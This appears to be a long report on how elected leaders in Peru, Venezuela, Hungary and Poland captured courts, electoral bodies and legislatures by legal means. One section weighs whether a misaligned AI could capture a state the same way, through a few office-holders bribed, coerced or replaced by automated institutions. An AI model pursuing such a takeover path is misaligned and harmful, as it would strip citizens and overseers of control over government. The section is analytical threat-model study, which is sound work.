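# How elected leaders captured institutions by legal means, and whether an AI could do the same

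## What it means to capture institutions by legal means

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of a democracy's checks on power by people who hold office. These checks are the bodies that can block a government, expose it or help to remove it, such as courts, legislatures, election authorities and broadcasters. Interest in the subject grew as military takeovers became rarer. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, found that the chance of a coup against a democracy fell to a thirty-year low after 1995. Meanwhile, more elected leaders were weakening the checks on themselves one at a time, through votes and decrees.

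Kim Lane Scheppele, who studies constitutions at Princeton, has a narrower term, autocratic legalism, for when a ruler uses an electoral mandate and valid legal change to remove the limits on their power. The political scientist Javier Corrales had already applied the phrase to Venezuela, where he also meant laws that the government twisted or did not enforce. Through autocratic legalism, a ruler achieves institutional capture, which is control of a body that ought to be independent, while its name, offices and procedures stay in place. A captured court still hears cases, and many of its judgments may be sound. McGee argues in *Autocratic legalism* that outside observers notice capture late because they use a checklist designed to detect broken or missing courts, and there are none.

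Most of the evidence comes from a few countries. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won 53 percent of the vote in 2010 but 68 percent of the seats in parliament. This gave it the supermajority needed to change the constitution, which in Hungary was two thirds of a single chamber. Fidesz then wrote a new constitution that no opposition party supported. In Venezuela, Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998 from outside the two dominant parties and had few allies in the rest of the state. He called an assembly to write a new constitution, under election rules that gave his supporters 95 percent of the seats for about 60 percent of the vote. The 1999 constitution strengthened the presidency and abolished the senate. In Peru, Alberto Fujimori, a political unknown, won the presidency in 1990, closed Congress in 1992, brought in a new constitution in 1993 and stayed in power until he resigned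 in November 2000.

### Coups, self-coups and corruption

Bermeo defines a coup as an illegal attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to oust a sitting executive. In a self-coup (*autogolpe* in Spanish), a leader who already holds office seizes unlawful powers. Bermeo means an elected president who suspends the constitution outright. She counted five self-coups in the 1990s, including Peru's, and only one in a democracy between 2000 and 2013, in Niger.

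Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher who studies how people might use AI to seize power, uses "self-coup" more broadly. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 AXRP interview, he treats it as the same thing as an "executive coup", and his main example is Venezuela's slow decline. The narrower usage is better for this report because the two routes need different people. A president who suspends a constitution overnight needs soldiers that same night, while one who amends it needs legislators and can wait for them. Haggard and Kaufman's *Backsliding* leaves coups and self-coups out of its definition on similar grounds, since it is concerned with threats that arise from the constitutional process itself.

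Ordinary corruption differs from capture because an official who takes money for a permit sells one decision and leaves the institution much as it was, whereas capture gives somebody ongoing control over what the institution decides. In practice the two mix. Vladimiro Montesinos, Fujimori's intelligence chief, paid politicians in cash for their loyalty, using bribery as a tool of capture. Haggard and Kaufman consider the possibility of a country with fair elections whose leaders answer to oligarchs instead of voters. They are reluctant to call that backsliding in itself because they think such arrangements mostly reflect an earlier decline in the checks on the executive.

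### Peru in 1992, and how far "legal" stretches

Fujimori had no majority in either house of Congress, but Congress passed almost all of his programme in the first two years and delegated special legislative powers to him (Mauceri, *Return of the caudillo*, 1997). Opposition hardened late in 1991, when Congress voted to repeal or modify a number of his decrees. On 5 April 1992 he suspended the constitution and dissolved Congress. He accused the legislature of obstructing economic reform and the campaign against terrorism, and the armed forces declared their support the next day (Immigration and Refugee Board of Canada, *Impact of the April 1992 Coup*, 1994).

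According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, troops with tanks occupied the Palace of Justice, soldiers kept deputies out of their offices, and the heads of both chambers spent the first days under house arrest. Decrees then removed thirteen Supreme Court justices and all eight members of the constitutional court. Later in April, they removed another 130 judges and prosecutors. The last of these decrees barred the dismissed judges from challenging it through *amparo*, the ordinary court remedy for a violated right.

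Fujimori clearly broke the law when he dissolved Congress. The 1979 constitution set out a procedure for dissolving the lower chamber, which he ignored, and it forbade dissolving the Senate. But he still acted through a legal document, a numbered decree law. Its fourth article dissolved Congress, and its fifth transferred the power to legislate to the government.

Fujimori restored the forms of democracy because foreign governments insisted. He had first intended to rule by decree and hold occasional plebiscites, and opinion polls showed that Peruvians overwhelmingly supported him. But the United States suspended aid, and the Organization of American States, the regional body of the Americas, raised the prospect of sanctions. In May 1992 he promised its foreign ministers an elected assembly. His supporters won control of that assembly in November, and voters approved its constitution on 31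 October 1993 with about 52 percent of the vote, a result narrow enough to embarrass the government. The new constitution allowed a president immediate re-election, which the old one, as the Inter-American Court of Human Rights records, had not. In 1995 Fujimori won again with 64 percent of the vote, this time with an absolute majority in Congress.

From then on, Fujimori could use deputies to get what he had once needed soldiers to get. *The Permanent Coup* (2005), a history of his presidency, describes a loyal majority that put a "veil of legality" over a constitution that no longer functioned. In 1996 that majority reinterpreted its own constitution so that he could run for a third term. When judges of the Constitutional Tribunal objected in 1997, Congress removed them, which Mauceri calls unconstitutional.

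Peru is an awkward case for the claim that leaders capture states legally. An act is formally valid if the body with authority over the matter passes it by the required procedure, whatever its purpose. Many of Fujimori's later acts meet that standard, but the Congress that passed them existed only because he had unlawfully closed the previous one. Poland's governing party, which took office in 2015, had no supermajority, so it worked through ordinary statutes, as McGee explains. It also made unlawful appointments to the constitutional court. Orbán had a two-thirds majority from the start and could do far more legally. In these few cases, leaders broke the law where an office-holder whose consent they needed was missing or refused.

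### Telling reform from capture

Governments change the rules for courts and elections all the time, and often they should. Most Peruvians thought their judges corrupt before Fujimori dismissed any. In Turkey, many of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's early measures weakened military and civilian elites whose democratic credentials were poor, and Bermeo reports that even critics considered these measures partly democratizing. A 2010 referendum then gave the president power to name fourteen of the seventeen constitutional judges, a change that an observer at the time could have defended in good faith. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees the judiciary, and within six months more than three thousand judges had lost their posts.

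What happens to the people already in office is a better guide to whether a change is reform or capture than its stated purpose, since governments claim to want efficiency and clean courts in either case. A new rule that applies as terms run out gives the present government a few vacancies at a time, while a rule that ends everyone's term at once lets it fill the whole body. The Inter-American Commission made a similar point about Peru's government, which it said could have pursued the existing cases against suspect magistrates and let them defend themselves. Instead, the government dismissed them first and considered their appeals afterwards.

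It also matters whether a rule or appointment is entrenched, meaning that the next government would find it hard to undo. Entrenchment alone is weak evidence of capture, because constitutions entrench basic rights for good reason. But a party that gives its own nominees longer terms than their predecessors had, as Fidesz did, is entrenching its own influence.

Governments criticised in this way usually reply that each contested rule already exists in some sound democracy. The Polish Government's 2018 paper *Differences and Similarities of the Judiciary Regulations in Poland* makes this argument at length. Poland had changed the council that proposes new judges so that parliament elected fifteen of its twenty-five members from among serving judges. The paper pointed out that Spain's parliament also elected most of the judges on its council, and that judges had no majority on the equivalent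 bodies in Denmark, although Danish courts had the best reputation for independence in Europe. The government did not claim that its law was a copy, but argued that nobody can know what the European standard is without comparing European countries, which is fair and puts some burden on the critics.

Scheppele replies that rules that are harmless separately can do harm in combination. Her example in *Worst Practices and the Transnational Legal Order* is the size of electoral districts. German law, as she describes it, let districts deviate from the average by up to 25 percent. If the average is 100,000 voters, one district can have 75,000 and another 125,000, and a vote in the smaller district then weighs five thirds as much as a vote in the larger one. This hardly affects the result in Germany, because half the seats come from party lists and are shared out so that each party ends up with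 its proportional share overall. Orbán's government used the same 25 percent limit to redraw all of Hungary's districts, but it took its method for allocating list seats from Italy, and that method compensated the winner. Together, the two borrowed rules gave Hungary one of the most disproportionate electoral systems in Europe.

Scheppele calls a state put together in this way a Frankenstate, and she concludes in the subtitle of *The rule of law and the Frankenstate* (2013) that governance checklists do not work.

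The Polish comparison with Spain has the same weakness, as the government's own table shows. Spain requires three fifths of parliament to elect the judges on its council and has no fallback. Poland also requires three fifths at first, but if that vote fails, a bare majority is enough. The government said that nobody had used the fallback and that opposition groups could put forward some of the candidates. Poland also cut short the terms of the council's sitting members, justifying this with a ruling of the constitutional court, where the governing party had by then placed friendly judges.

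In November 2019 the Court of Justice of the European Union used reasoning similar to Scheppele's when it ruled on a new disciplinary chamber in Poland's Supreme Court. The chamber had sole jurisdiction over disputes about the forced retirement of Supreme Court judges, consisted only of new appointees, and had unusual autonomy. The Court held that none of these facts alone need cast doubt on the chamber's independence, but that together they might. According to eucrim's *CJEU Rules on Independence of Poland’s Disciplinary Chamber of the Supreme Court*, the Court also accepted the judicial council's role in choosing the members, provided that the council was itself independent enough of parliament and government.

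The reply can be abused, because anyone who dislikes a reform can call it sinister in combination with something else. It is convincing when the critic can name the safeguard that made the rule harmless where it came from and show that the borrower left it out, as Scheppele can for the German districts.

### Voters, office-holders and enforcers

A ruler's constituency here means the people whose continued support the ruler needs. They fall into three groups. Voters give the ruler a mandate. Office-holders are the deputies, judges, commissioners and civil servants whose votes or signatures make an act valid. Enforcers are the police, soldiers and others who carry out decisions against people who resist.

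In April 1992, polls suggested that Fujimori had the support of voters, and he also had the support of the enforcers. He lacked enough support among office-holders, so he had soldiers close Congress. That made him dependent on the army, and not all of it was loyal. In November 1992, shortly before the assembly election, the authorities discovered a plot by serving and retired officers to depose him and restore the 1979 constitution. Orbán controlled two thirds of parliament, so he never needed soldiers to do anything outside their ordinary duties.

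The greatest practical advantage of using legal means may be that soldiers don't have to choose a side. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, explains that soldiers in a coup mostly try to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince each unit that the others have already accepted the result. When a leader uses a properly enacted statute instead, soldiers don't have to guess who will win, and they keep obeying the government as before.

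Capturing an institution can involve a small number of office-holders. Peru's Congress after 1995 was a single chamber of 120 deputies, so 61 made a majority. Haggard and Kaufman conclude that control of the legislature is not sufficient for an executive to concentrate power but is probably necessary, since a compliant legislature approves appointments and rewrites the laws on courts, the press and elections. But deputies can change their minds. Carlos Ferrero, a member of Fujimori's caucus, said on television on election night in 1995 that the victory entitled the president to do whatever he liked. He later broke with the caucus over the plan for a third term and became one of its sharpest opponents, though few of his colleagues followed him.

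### The argument about AI

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. The history of legal capture suggests an argument about what such a system could do:

1. Institutions can be captured by acts that are each formally valid.
2. Those acts need only a limited number of office-holders.
3. An AI could obtain the acts from those people, or perform them itself.
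4. Captured institutions hold even when the public turns against them.

Therefore an AI could capture a state without force and without a following.

Hungary is the best case for the claim about formal validity, while Peru and Poland cast some doubt on it. The claim about numbers is true as arithmetic, but it doesn't explain why the deputies vote as they do. If sixty-one deputies obey a president because his popularity wins them their seats, he does have a mass following, and its support reaches him through them. If they obey for money or out of fear, as some did under Montesinos, a mass following matters less. An AI without voters would need deputies who obey for money or out of fear, or would need to give the others some substitute for popularity.

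An AI might capture institutions by either of two routes, which fail in different ways. It might work through human officials who keep their powers, or it might operate inside an automated institution, a public body in which AI systems take or prepare most of the decisions that officials used to take. In the AXRP interview, Davidson gives a reason to take the second route seriously. Leaders who want to concentrate power depend on many human helpers, who have scruples and want justifications, and sufficiently capable AI could replace those helpers, including soldiers. In his scenario, though, the orders come from a human head of state, who already holds an office that others recognise. A misaligned AI starts with no office or mandate and would have to rely on those held by others.

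The claim that captured institutions hold against the public assumes that police will still carry out the orders of a government that has lost public support. Fujimori's fall counts against this claim. In September 2000, after an election campaign in which protesters pelted him with fruit and eggs, a leaked video showed Montesinos bribing a congressman, and within about two months Fujimori was gone. In *Legislative Capture in Hungary*, Enyedi and Mikola (2024) judged that the Hungarian government's room for manoeuvre had grown every year since 2010, despite opposition victories in local elections, resistance from parts of the judiciary and the constraints of EU membership. But Orbán won every national election in those years, so the Hungarian case cannot show how well captured institutions hold after a government loses the support of voters.

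## From an election win to control of the rules

Orbán and Chávez both turned an election win into the power to rewrite the constitution. Orbán's party had a supermajority from the first day, so its own deputies could change the constitution. Chávez had the presidency but only a minority in Congress, so he went back to the voters and asked them to approve a new body with authority over Congress.

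### Venezuela's three votes in 1999

Chávez won the presidency in December 1998 with 56.2 percent of the vote. A month earlier, his party had taken only about 20 percent in the congressional elections. According to Kornblith's *Elecciones y referendos en Venezuela*, a history of these votes, the established parties had scheduled the congressional elections first because they feared that a Chávez victory would help his candidates win seats. The plan worked, and he took office without control of Congress. The 1961 constitution also had no procedure for calling a constituent assembly, a body that writes a new constitution.

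Chávez first needed a favourable ruling from judges he had not appointed. On 19 January 1999, two weeks before his inauguration, the Supreme Court ruled that a consultative referendum could be used to call a constituent assembly. The old Congress had added this kind of referendum to the election law in 1997. On 2 February, hours after taking his oath on the existing constitution, Chávez signed the decree calling the referendum.

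On 25 April, voters decided two referendum questions. About 3.6 million voted to call an assembly and 300,000 voted against. The rules for electing it, which the government had drafted and the electoral council had partly amended, passed by about 3.3 million votes to 513,000. More than 62 percent of registered voters did not vote, including most of Chávez's opponents, who were demoralised and ran no real campaign.

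The second question mattered more than it seemed to, because the new rules dropped proportional representation, the principle on which Venezuela had elected its legislatures since 1958. Under that principle, a party with 40 percent of the votes gets roughly 40 percent of the seats. The Organization of American States sent observers, and its *Report of the Electoral Observation Mission in the Republic of Venezuela* (2000) describes the new system. The assembly had 131 seats. Indigenous communities chose three members by their own customs, the states elected 104, and the country as a whole elected 24. Each voter had as many votes as there were seats in their state, plus up to ten for the national seats. The candidates with the most votes won. The ballot listed candidates alphabetically, with photographs but no party symbols.

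Rules like these favor the side that spreads its votes over the right number of candidates. Chávez's alliance, the Polo Patriótico, ran a single slate of 124 candidates, enough to fill every state seat and twenty of the national seats. Its opponents ran about a thousand candidates, most of them nominally independent, who competed with each other for the same voters.

Suppose 100 voters each use all ten of their national votes, and 60 of them support the government. The government's supporters have 600 votes, and if they divide these evenly among twenty candidates, each candidate gets 30. The 40 opponents have 400 votes. The ballot had 93 national candidates, so the opponents' votes are scattered over the other 73, who average between five and six each. An opposition candidate needs several times that average to beat a government candidate. In the real election, the government won twenty of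 the 24 national seats and opposition candidates won the other four. In the state of Zulia, where 107 candidates ran for 13 seats, the government won all 13.

Dividing votes evenly takes organisation, because supporters have to know which names to mark. The alliance distributed its slate by zones, in lists that people called "Kinos Chávez". The observers saw party supporters handing out material called "Chávez's key" near some polling places.

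Kornblith's count supports Scheppele's figure of 95 percent of the seats. It gives 122 members from the government's slate and three indigenous members who sided with it, or 125 of 131. The share of the vote is less certain, with Scheppele putting it at 60 percent and Kornblith at around 65. The counting method may explain part of the difference, since each voter could cast ten national votes and up to thirteen state votes, and the electoral council recorded every unused choice as an invalid vote. On either figure, candidates who received at least a third of the vote won only about a twentieth of the seats.

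Much of the opposition had welcomed these rules. Since the mid-1980s, reformers of many kinds had demanded the right to vote for individuals instead of closed party lists, which they blamed for the dominance of the two old parties. According to Kornblith, opposition groups backed the change enthusiastically and then campaigned as if proportional representation still applied. Officials also gave the government's candidates an unfair advantage by using public money and buildings to promote them. The electoral council was still independent enough that it resolved to fine the president for campaigning.

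### What the assembly did with its majority

The assembly met in August 1999 and declared that its power was "original", meaning the existing constitution did not bind it. The Supreme Court had struck that idea from the election rules in April. The assembly then tried to dissolve Congress and, after some bargaining, let it continue as little more than a few committees. This time the Supreme Court gave way and ruled that the assembly's acts stood above the constitution.

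On 15 December, voters approved the new constitution by 72 percent to 28, with 56 percent abstaining. According to IFES, an organisation that compiles election results, the constitution abolished the Senate, lengthened the president's term from five years to six and allowed one immediate re-election. Under the old constitution, a former president had to wait two terms before running again.

The new constitution would take effect once the government printed it in the official gazette. Kornblith writes that the authorities deliberately delayed this until 29 December, while the country was preoccupied with catastrophic landslides in the state of Vargas. During the two-week delay, the assembly removed the attorney general, the comptroller, the legislature, the heads of the judiciary and the electoral council, and named replacements who sided with the government. Neither the old constitution nor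 the new one allowed this, but the assembly relied on the Supreme Court's ruling that the assembly's acts stood above both.

Venezuela is therefore a weaker example of legal capture than the sequence of referendums suggests. Voters approved the assembly and the constitution, but they never voted on the December appointments, which gave Chávez's side the offices that were supposed to check it. His following was also fairly small. About 33 percent of registered voters chose him in December 1998, and about 30 percent voted yes on the constitution a year later. The rest were divided or stayed home.

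### Filling the electoral council

The members of the council that had tried to fine Chávez were among those who lost their posts that December. Under the 1997 law, Congress chose the council's seven members, who had no party affiliation. The new constitution kept the ban on party ties and, as the Venezuelan constitutional lawyer Brewer-Carías (2015) explains, required two thirds of the National Assembly to elect the council. On paper this was a strong safeguard, because a government with a smaller majority would have to agree on the members with its opponents.

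It failed because another body could make the appointments when the deputies did not. In 2003, the National Assembly could not agree on a council, so the Supreme Court appointed one. Approval did not come only from Chávez's supporters. The Carter Center, an American organisation that observes elections, had proposed this solution and applauded the court for adopting it. But the court made further appointments in 2005, 2014 and 2016, according to Diario El Vistazo. It named a council again in 2020, and Diario de Los Andes reports that the council's new president was one of the court's own judges.

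The 2014 appointments took a week. The Carter Center's *Occasional Report on Venezuela's Political Electoral Context* says that the National Assembly announced on 22 December that it would use "legislative omission", which lets the court step in when the legislature fails to perform a duty. The court ruled on 26 December and swore in the new members on 29 December. Brewer-Carías calls this a coup d'état, which is a strong term for a court ruling, but his objection is sound. The two-thirds rule forces a government to bargain only if it loses something when the bargaining fails. A government that expects friendly judges to fill the posts can wait. Poland's fallback to a bare majority for its judicial council had the same weakness.

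The ban on party ties was not very effective either. Caracas Chronicles' *Unconstitutional decisions #4,931,674 and #4,931,675* (2006), a post on a blog critical of the government, noted that one of the substitute members just elected by the National Assembly had worked on Chávez's 1998 campaign, and that another had been a deputy for a different party until a few months before. The post acknowledged that substitutes were mostly ornamental.

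Control of other offices let the government keep candidates off the ballot. The comptroller general, who audits public spending, could bar people from public office for up to fifteen years over administrative irregularities, without a criminal trial. Such a ban stopped Leopoldo López, a popular opposition mayor, from running for mayor of greater Caracas in 2008. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled in 2011 that only a criminal court could take away his right to stand, but Venezuela's Supreme Court declared the judgment unenforceable. The same kind of ban kept María Corina Machado out of the 2024 presidential election.

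In Peru, Montesinos had to bribe election judges to get the decisions he wanted. Venezuela's government had a say in who held such posts, which costs less than bribery and leaves less to hide.

### Hungary's supermajority in 2010

Orbán inherited the election system that gave him his supermajority. The parties that negotiated Hungary's move to democracy in 1989 wrote an election law that combined single-member districts with party lists but did not ensure that a party's share of seats would match its share of votes. The largest party tended to sweep the districts, and the list seats did little to balance this. Scheppele's *How Viktor Orbán Wins* (2022) recounts that the winner in 1990 got 43 percent of the seats with 25 percent of the vote. In 1994, the Socialists got 54 percent of the seats with 33 percent of the vote.

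In 2010, Fidesz won 67.88 percent of the seats in Hungary's parliament, according to the University of Navarra's *How to vote in Hungary’s 2026 elections?*. That comes to 262 of 386 seats, four more than a two-thirds majority required. With five fewer seats, Orbán would still have had a comfortable majority but not enough votes to amend the constitution.

After 1994, the Socialists and their liberal partners governed with 72 percent of the seats, enough to amend the constitution on their own. To reassure everyone else, they added a clause that required four fifths of parliament to approve a new constitution, but they let two thirds amend the clause itself. Fidesz's deputies deleted it early in their first year, which left them free to replace the whole constitution. They amended the old constitution twelve times that year. Parliament passed the new one, which the government had drafted behind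 closed doors, after nine days of debate.

Once Hungarians had voted in April 2010, the remaining steps needed only the support of deputies. Scheppele writes that Orbán has personally approved every Fidesz candidate since 2010, and that he reportedly keeps a signed letter of resignation from every minister.

### The election law of 2011

The new constitution cut parliament by about half, from 386 seats to 199 according to the online magazine Europe & Me. The cut was popular because many people thought parliament was too large and expensive. Of the new seats, 106 belong to single-member districts and 93 to national party lists. Hungarians who live in the country cast one vote for a district candidate and one for a list.

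A smaller parliament needed new districts. The government drew them in private and wrote their boundaries into a cardinal law, which only a two-thirds majority can change. The smallest district had about 60,000 voters and the largest about 90,000. The large ones were mostly in left-wing strongholds, so each vote there counted for less. Scheppele cites a calculation by the Budapest research institute Political Capital that, with equal votes for Fidesz and the left, the map would put Fidesz ten seats ahead. On the same map, Fidesz would have won the 2006 election, which it lost.

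The districts grew more unequal as people moved. The Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR), which observes elections for a group of 57 states, examined this in *Hungary, Parliamentary Elections and Referendum, 3 April 2022* (2022). The law usually allows a new district to deviate from the average by up to 15 percent, and requires parliament to redraw any district that deviates by more than 20 percent. After the 2018 election, some districts were over that limit. The election office sent the justice ministry a corrected map in August 2020, but the ministry never put it before parliament. When an opposition deputy proposed the same map that December, parliament voted it down, and the majority gained from not redrawing the districts as its own law required.

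The 2011 law also abolished the second round of voting. Previously, if nobody won more than half the votes in a district, there was a runoff, and the losing parties could unite behind the stronger challenger. Now the candidate with the most votes wins, even with 35 percent. In 2014, Fidesz took 91 percent of the districts with 45 percent of the vote, against a split opposition.

The opposition parties' obvious response was to run together, but the rules on lists made this difficult. A single party needs 5 percent of the vote to win list seats, an alliance of two needs 10 percent, and an alliance of three or more needs 15 percent. A party that wants its own list also has to run its own candidates in a minimum number of districts, where they compete with the candidates of its would-be allies. In 2020, as the opposition moved towards a single alliance, parliament raised that minimum from 27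 districts to 71. There was a legitimate reason for tightening the rule, because people had been setting up fake parties to collect public campaign money. But the justice ministry had proposed a minimum of only 50, and an independent deputy's amendment raised the figure. Parliament passed the package by 134 votes to 60.

### Winner compensation

In many mixed electoral systems, the election authority adds votes for losing district candidates to their parties' national list totals, because those votes elected nobody. Hungary already did this before 2011, but the new law compensated the winner's party as well. That party carries over the votes by which its candidate beat the runner-up, minus the one vote needed to win, according to the National Election Office's *Parliamentary elections* page.

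Suppose that party A wins a district with 20,000 votes, against 15,000 for party B and 5,000 for party C. A needed 15,001 votes to win, so it carries the other 4,999 to its list. B and C carry all their votes to their lists, if those lists pass the threshold. Political Capital's *Understanding the Hungarian electoral system* gives almost the same example.

Now suppose that the same 40,000 people also vote for the same parties on the list ballot. The list totals are then as follows:

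| | Party A | Party B | Party C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes on the list ballot | 20,000 | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Total if only losers carry votes over | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Total with winner compensation | 24,999 | 30,000 | 10,000 |

A's share of the combined total rises from 33 percent to 38 percent. If every district voted this way, A would get 36 of the 93 list seats instead of 31, as well as all 106 district seats.

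A gains twice from 4,999 of its votes, which help to elect a deputy and then count again towards the list. The people who cast them got the deputy they wanted, unlike B's voters. The usual defence is that these votes were wasted too, since A would have won without them, and that is true of any single vote in the surplus. B still carries over more votes than A, so winner compensation cancels only part of the correction for losing votes. It cancels more when the winner's lead is larger.

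In the 2022 election, Fidesz and its small partner won 54.13 percent of the list vote and 68 percent of the seats. They took 87 of the 106 districts and 48 list seats, for a total of 135 out of 199. The six-party opposition alliance won 34 percent of the vote and 57 seats. Changing the constitution takes two thirds of the seats, or 133, so Fidesz had two to spare. Scheppele estimates that winner compensation was worth six seats that year, so without it Fidesz would have had about 129 and could not have changed the constitution alone. She puts the gain at six seats in 2014 and five in 2018, when Fidesz had exactly 133.

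With a margin that thin, several rules could each have been decisive. Before the 2014 election, Orbán's government had given citizenship and a list vote to ethnic Hungarians in neighbouring countries, who could vote by post. Fidesz won about 95 percent of these votes. They were worth 1 to 2.5 seats at each election, which alone was enough to lift the party over two thirds in 2014 and 2018.

It is harder to show that the rules decided who governed. A party that leads by twenty points will win under almost any system, and ODIHR's observers found the 2022 voting well administered, although they thought the campaign unfair. The old law had also turned 53 percent of the vote into 68 percent of the seats. Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in 2014 and 2018 with less than half the vote, which is the clearest sign that the new law helped it, although its opponents' division also helped. Scheppele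 also suspects that Fidesz moved supporters into close districts after a 2021 law let people register where they did not live. ODIHR agreed that the law weakened a safeguard but found no substantial rise in registrations in the districts.

Scheppele concluded in 2022 that Orbán could remain in power indefinitely as long as he controlled the election rules. In April 2026 the same rules gave the party of his opponent, Péter Magyar, two thirds of the seats with 53 percent of the vote. Kelemen (2026), in *How Hungary Escaped Electoral Autocracy*, explains that Orbán had built the system to favour the largest party because he assumed that would always be his own.

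### How many people it took

The second premise of the argument about AI was that capture needs only a limited number of office-holders, and the numbers were small in both Hungary and Venezuela. Orbán needed 258 deputies in the old parliament and 133 in the new one. In Venezuela's constituent assembly, 66 members made a majority, and later a few judges could fill the electoral council. Even fewer people may decide what an official act contains. Hungary's National Election Commission made more than 360 decisions during the 2022 election, mostly by voting on texts drafted in advance. In the sessions that ODIHR observed, members amended the drafts on complaints and appeals in only six cases, and only slightly.

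However, the deputies had to vote together repeatedly. After adopting the new constitution, parliament passed hundreds of laws to go with it, and it changed the election rules five times between 2018 and 2021 alone. When Fidesz had exactly 133 seats, a single deputy could have blocked a constitutional amendment by refusing to vote for it.

Chávez needed a wider range of people. His voters had to turn out four times in about a year, and at the start he depended on Supreme Court judges who owed him nothing. If they had ruled in January 1999 that only Congress could change the constitution, he would have had to bargain with his opponents or break the law openly, as Fujimori had.

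The deputies had good reason to stay loyal. Orbán decided who could run for Fidesz, and a place on the ticket was very valuable because so many people voted for the party. Most members of Venezuela's assembly were there because they had been on Chávez's list. This discipline came from the leaders' support among voters, which a count of office-holders leaves out. An AI without that support would need some other way to keep 133 deputies voting together for years.

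## How courts were captured

A majority in parliament can pass a law, but judges can strike it down or refuse to apply it. The courts with the most power to do this were small. Hungary's Constitutional Court had eleven seats in 2010, Venezuela's Supreme Tribunal of Justice had twenty in 2004, and Peru's Constitutional Tribunal had seven. *A Hybrid Judiciary in a Hybrid Regime* (Hanelt and Vincze, 2023) points out that friendly judges can also help a government by approving measures that would otherwise hurt it politically and by punishing its opponents.

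### Nominations and new seats in Hungary

Before 2010, a committee in which every party had equal weight nominated candidates for Hungary's Constitutional Court, and parliament elected them by a two-thirds vote. Vincze's *Schrödinger's Judiciary* (2024) explains that government and opposition used the committee to nominate equal numbers of judges, although they sometimes broke the bargain and voted down each other's candidates. In July 2010, Fidesz changed the nomination rules so that it no longer needed the other parties' consent. It did not need to change the two-thirds requirement because it held two thirds of the seats.

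New nomination rules help a governing party only when there are seats to fill. Call (2023), in *Explaining Authoritarian Populist Behavior in Hungary*, counts nine sitting judges in 2010, of whom left-wing governments had elected four, right-wing governments four and a bipartisan majority one. In 2011, Fidesz raised the number of seats from eleven to fifteen. In late 2012 its appointees still held only seven of them, and the court could still strike down a plan to make voters register before elections. Fidesz had its majority by spring 2013, three years after it came to power.

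Call also cites figures from the constitutional lawyer Zoltán Szente on how the judges voted. All but one of Orbán's appointees sided with the government in 72 to 97 percent of cases, compared with 3 to 45 percent for judges appointed earlier. The exception regularly ruled against it. The new judges may have voted this way without being told to. A government that can choose judges freely will find lawyers who already agree with it, so it doesn't need to give orders that might leak.

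### Taking powers away and giving them back

While Fidesz waited for its majority on the court, it reduced what the court could decide. In 2010 the judges struck down a retroactive 98 percent tax on severance pay. The same day, the leader of Fidesz's deputies proposed a new version of the tax and said the court's broad role in budget matters was no longer appropriate. Parliament then sharply cut the court's powers over public finances. Anyone had been able to challenge any law, but from 2012 the new constitution let individuals challenge only laws that had harmed them. In 2013, a constitutional amendment annulled the court's rulings from before the new constitution, which allowed Fidesz to bring back measures the judges had rejected.

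But the government also gave the court more work. Individuals could now ask it to review the judgments of ordinary courts, a reform that Vincze thinks was needed. Because people expected a large number of minor complaints, the four new seats looked like help for a busy court. Erdoğan's 2010 changes to Turkey's constitutional court had also combined new seats with new work.

Once Fidesz had its majority, the government could use the Constitutional Court to support its positions. From 2015 it asked the court to interpret the constitution on sensitive questions and, according to Vincze, always got the answer it hoped for. In 2018 the judges accepted a complaint from the National Bank against a judgment of the Kúria, Hungary's Supreme Court. Vincze says accepting it contradicted the plain text of the law. The decision gave public bodies a way to appeal to the Constitutional Court when they lost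 in the ordinary courts.

### Venezuela's court law of 2004

Chávez's supporters had only a slim majority in the National Assembly, but they packed the Supreme Tribunal much faster. By early 2004, Venezuelan lawyers generally believed that its twenty justices were split evenly between his allies and his opponents. Two rulings had angered him. In August 2002, a narrow majority of the tribunal found too little evidence to prosecute four generals accused of taking part in the attempted coup that April. In March 2004, the electoral chamber restored about 876,000 signatures to a petition for a referendum on removing him, although the constitutional chamber, where his allies had a majority, overruled that decision a week later.

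Human Rights Watch's *The Courts* describes the law that Chávez signed that May, which added two justices to each of the tribunal's six chambers, raising the total from 20 to 32. The existing justices had all received at least two thirds of the Assembly's votes. Under the new law, a nominee who fell short of two thirds in three votes needed only a simple majority in a fourth. As with the electoral council, this fallback left the government no reason to bargain for a two-thirds majority.

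The law also made it easier to remove justices. The constitution required a two-thirds vote for removal, but the new law let a simple majority achieve the same result by voting to "nullify" the appointment of a justice whose public attitude undermined the court's prestige. In June the Assembly annulled the appointment of Franklin Arrieche, who had written the ruling on the generals. In July two justices behind the ruling on the signatures resigned because the law exposed them to indefinite suspension.

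By the end of the year, the governing coalition had filled those three seats and the twelve new ones with its allies. If the tribunal had been split ten to ten and all three departing justices were opponents, Chávez's side now had 25 of the 32 seats. The majority may have been larger, because Caracas Chronicles' *How Independent is Venezuela’s Supreme Tribunal of Justice?* (2024) reports seventeen new justices.

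The law's defenders said the justices were overworked, but four sitting justices and a former one told Human Rights Watch that only two of the six chambers struggled with their caseloads. The defenders also accused hostile justices of ruling for political reasons. Human Rights Watch accepts that some may have done so, but argues that the answer was to protect the court from politics on both sides.

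### Counting the tribunal's rulings

Four Venezuelan lawyers later examined 45,474 decisions by three chambers of the enlarged tribunal. According to the summary in Caracas Chronicles' *Red justice in numbers* (2014), they found that the court had never ruled against the government. The lawyers' own counts for 2005 to 2013, in Un Estado de Derecho's *Informe alternativo al cuarto informe periódico de la República Bolivariana de Venezuela* (2015), are less absolute.

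| Type of decision in the administrative chamber | Total | Rejected | Granted at least in part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits to annul official acts | 1,197 | 1,079 | 118 |
| Suits for damages against public bodies | 363 | 274 | 89 |
| Requests by private parties for urgent orders | 966 | 949 | 17 |
| Requests by public bodies for urgent orders | 100 | 1 | 99 |

About 9 percent of the constitutional chamber's 20,798 decisions concerned direct challenges to public authorities. Claimants won at least something in 7 percent of those, or roughly 130 decisions. Most of the suits to annul rules were against states and municipalities, but the chamber also upheld two challenges to presidential decrees, one about ports and one about the state's legal office.

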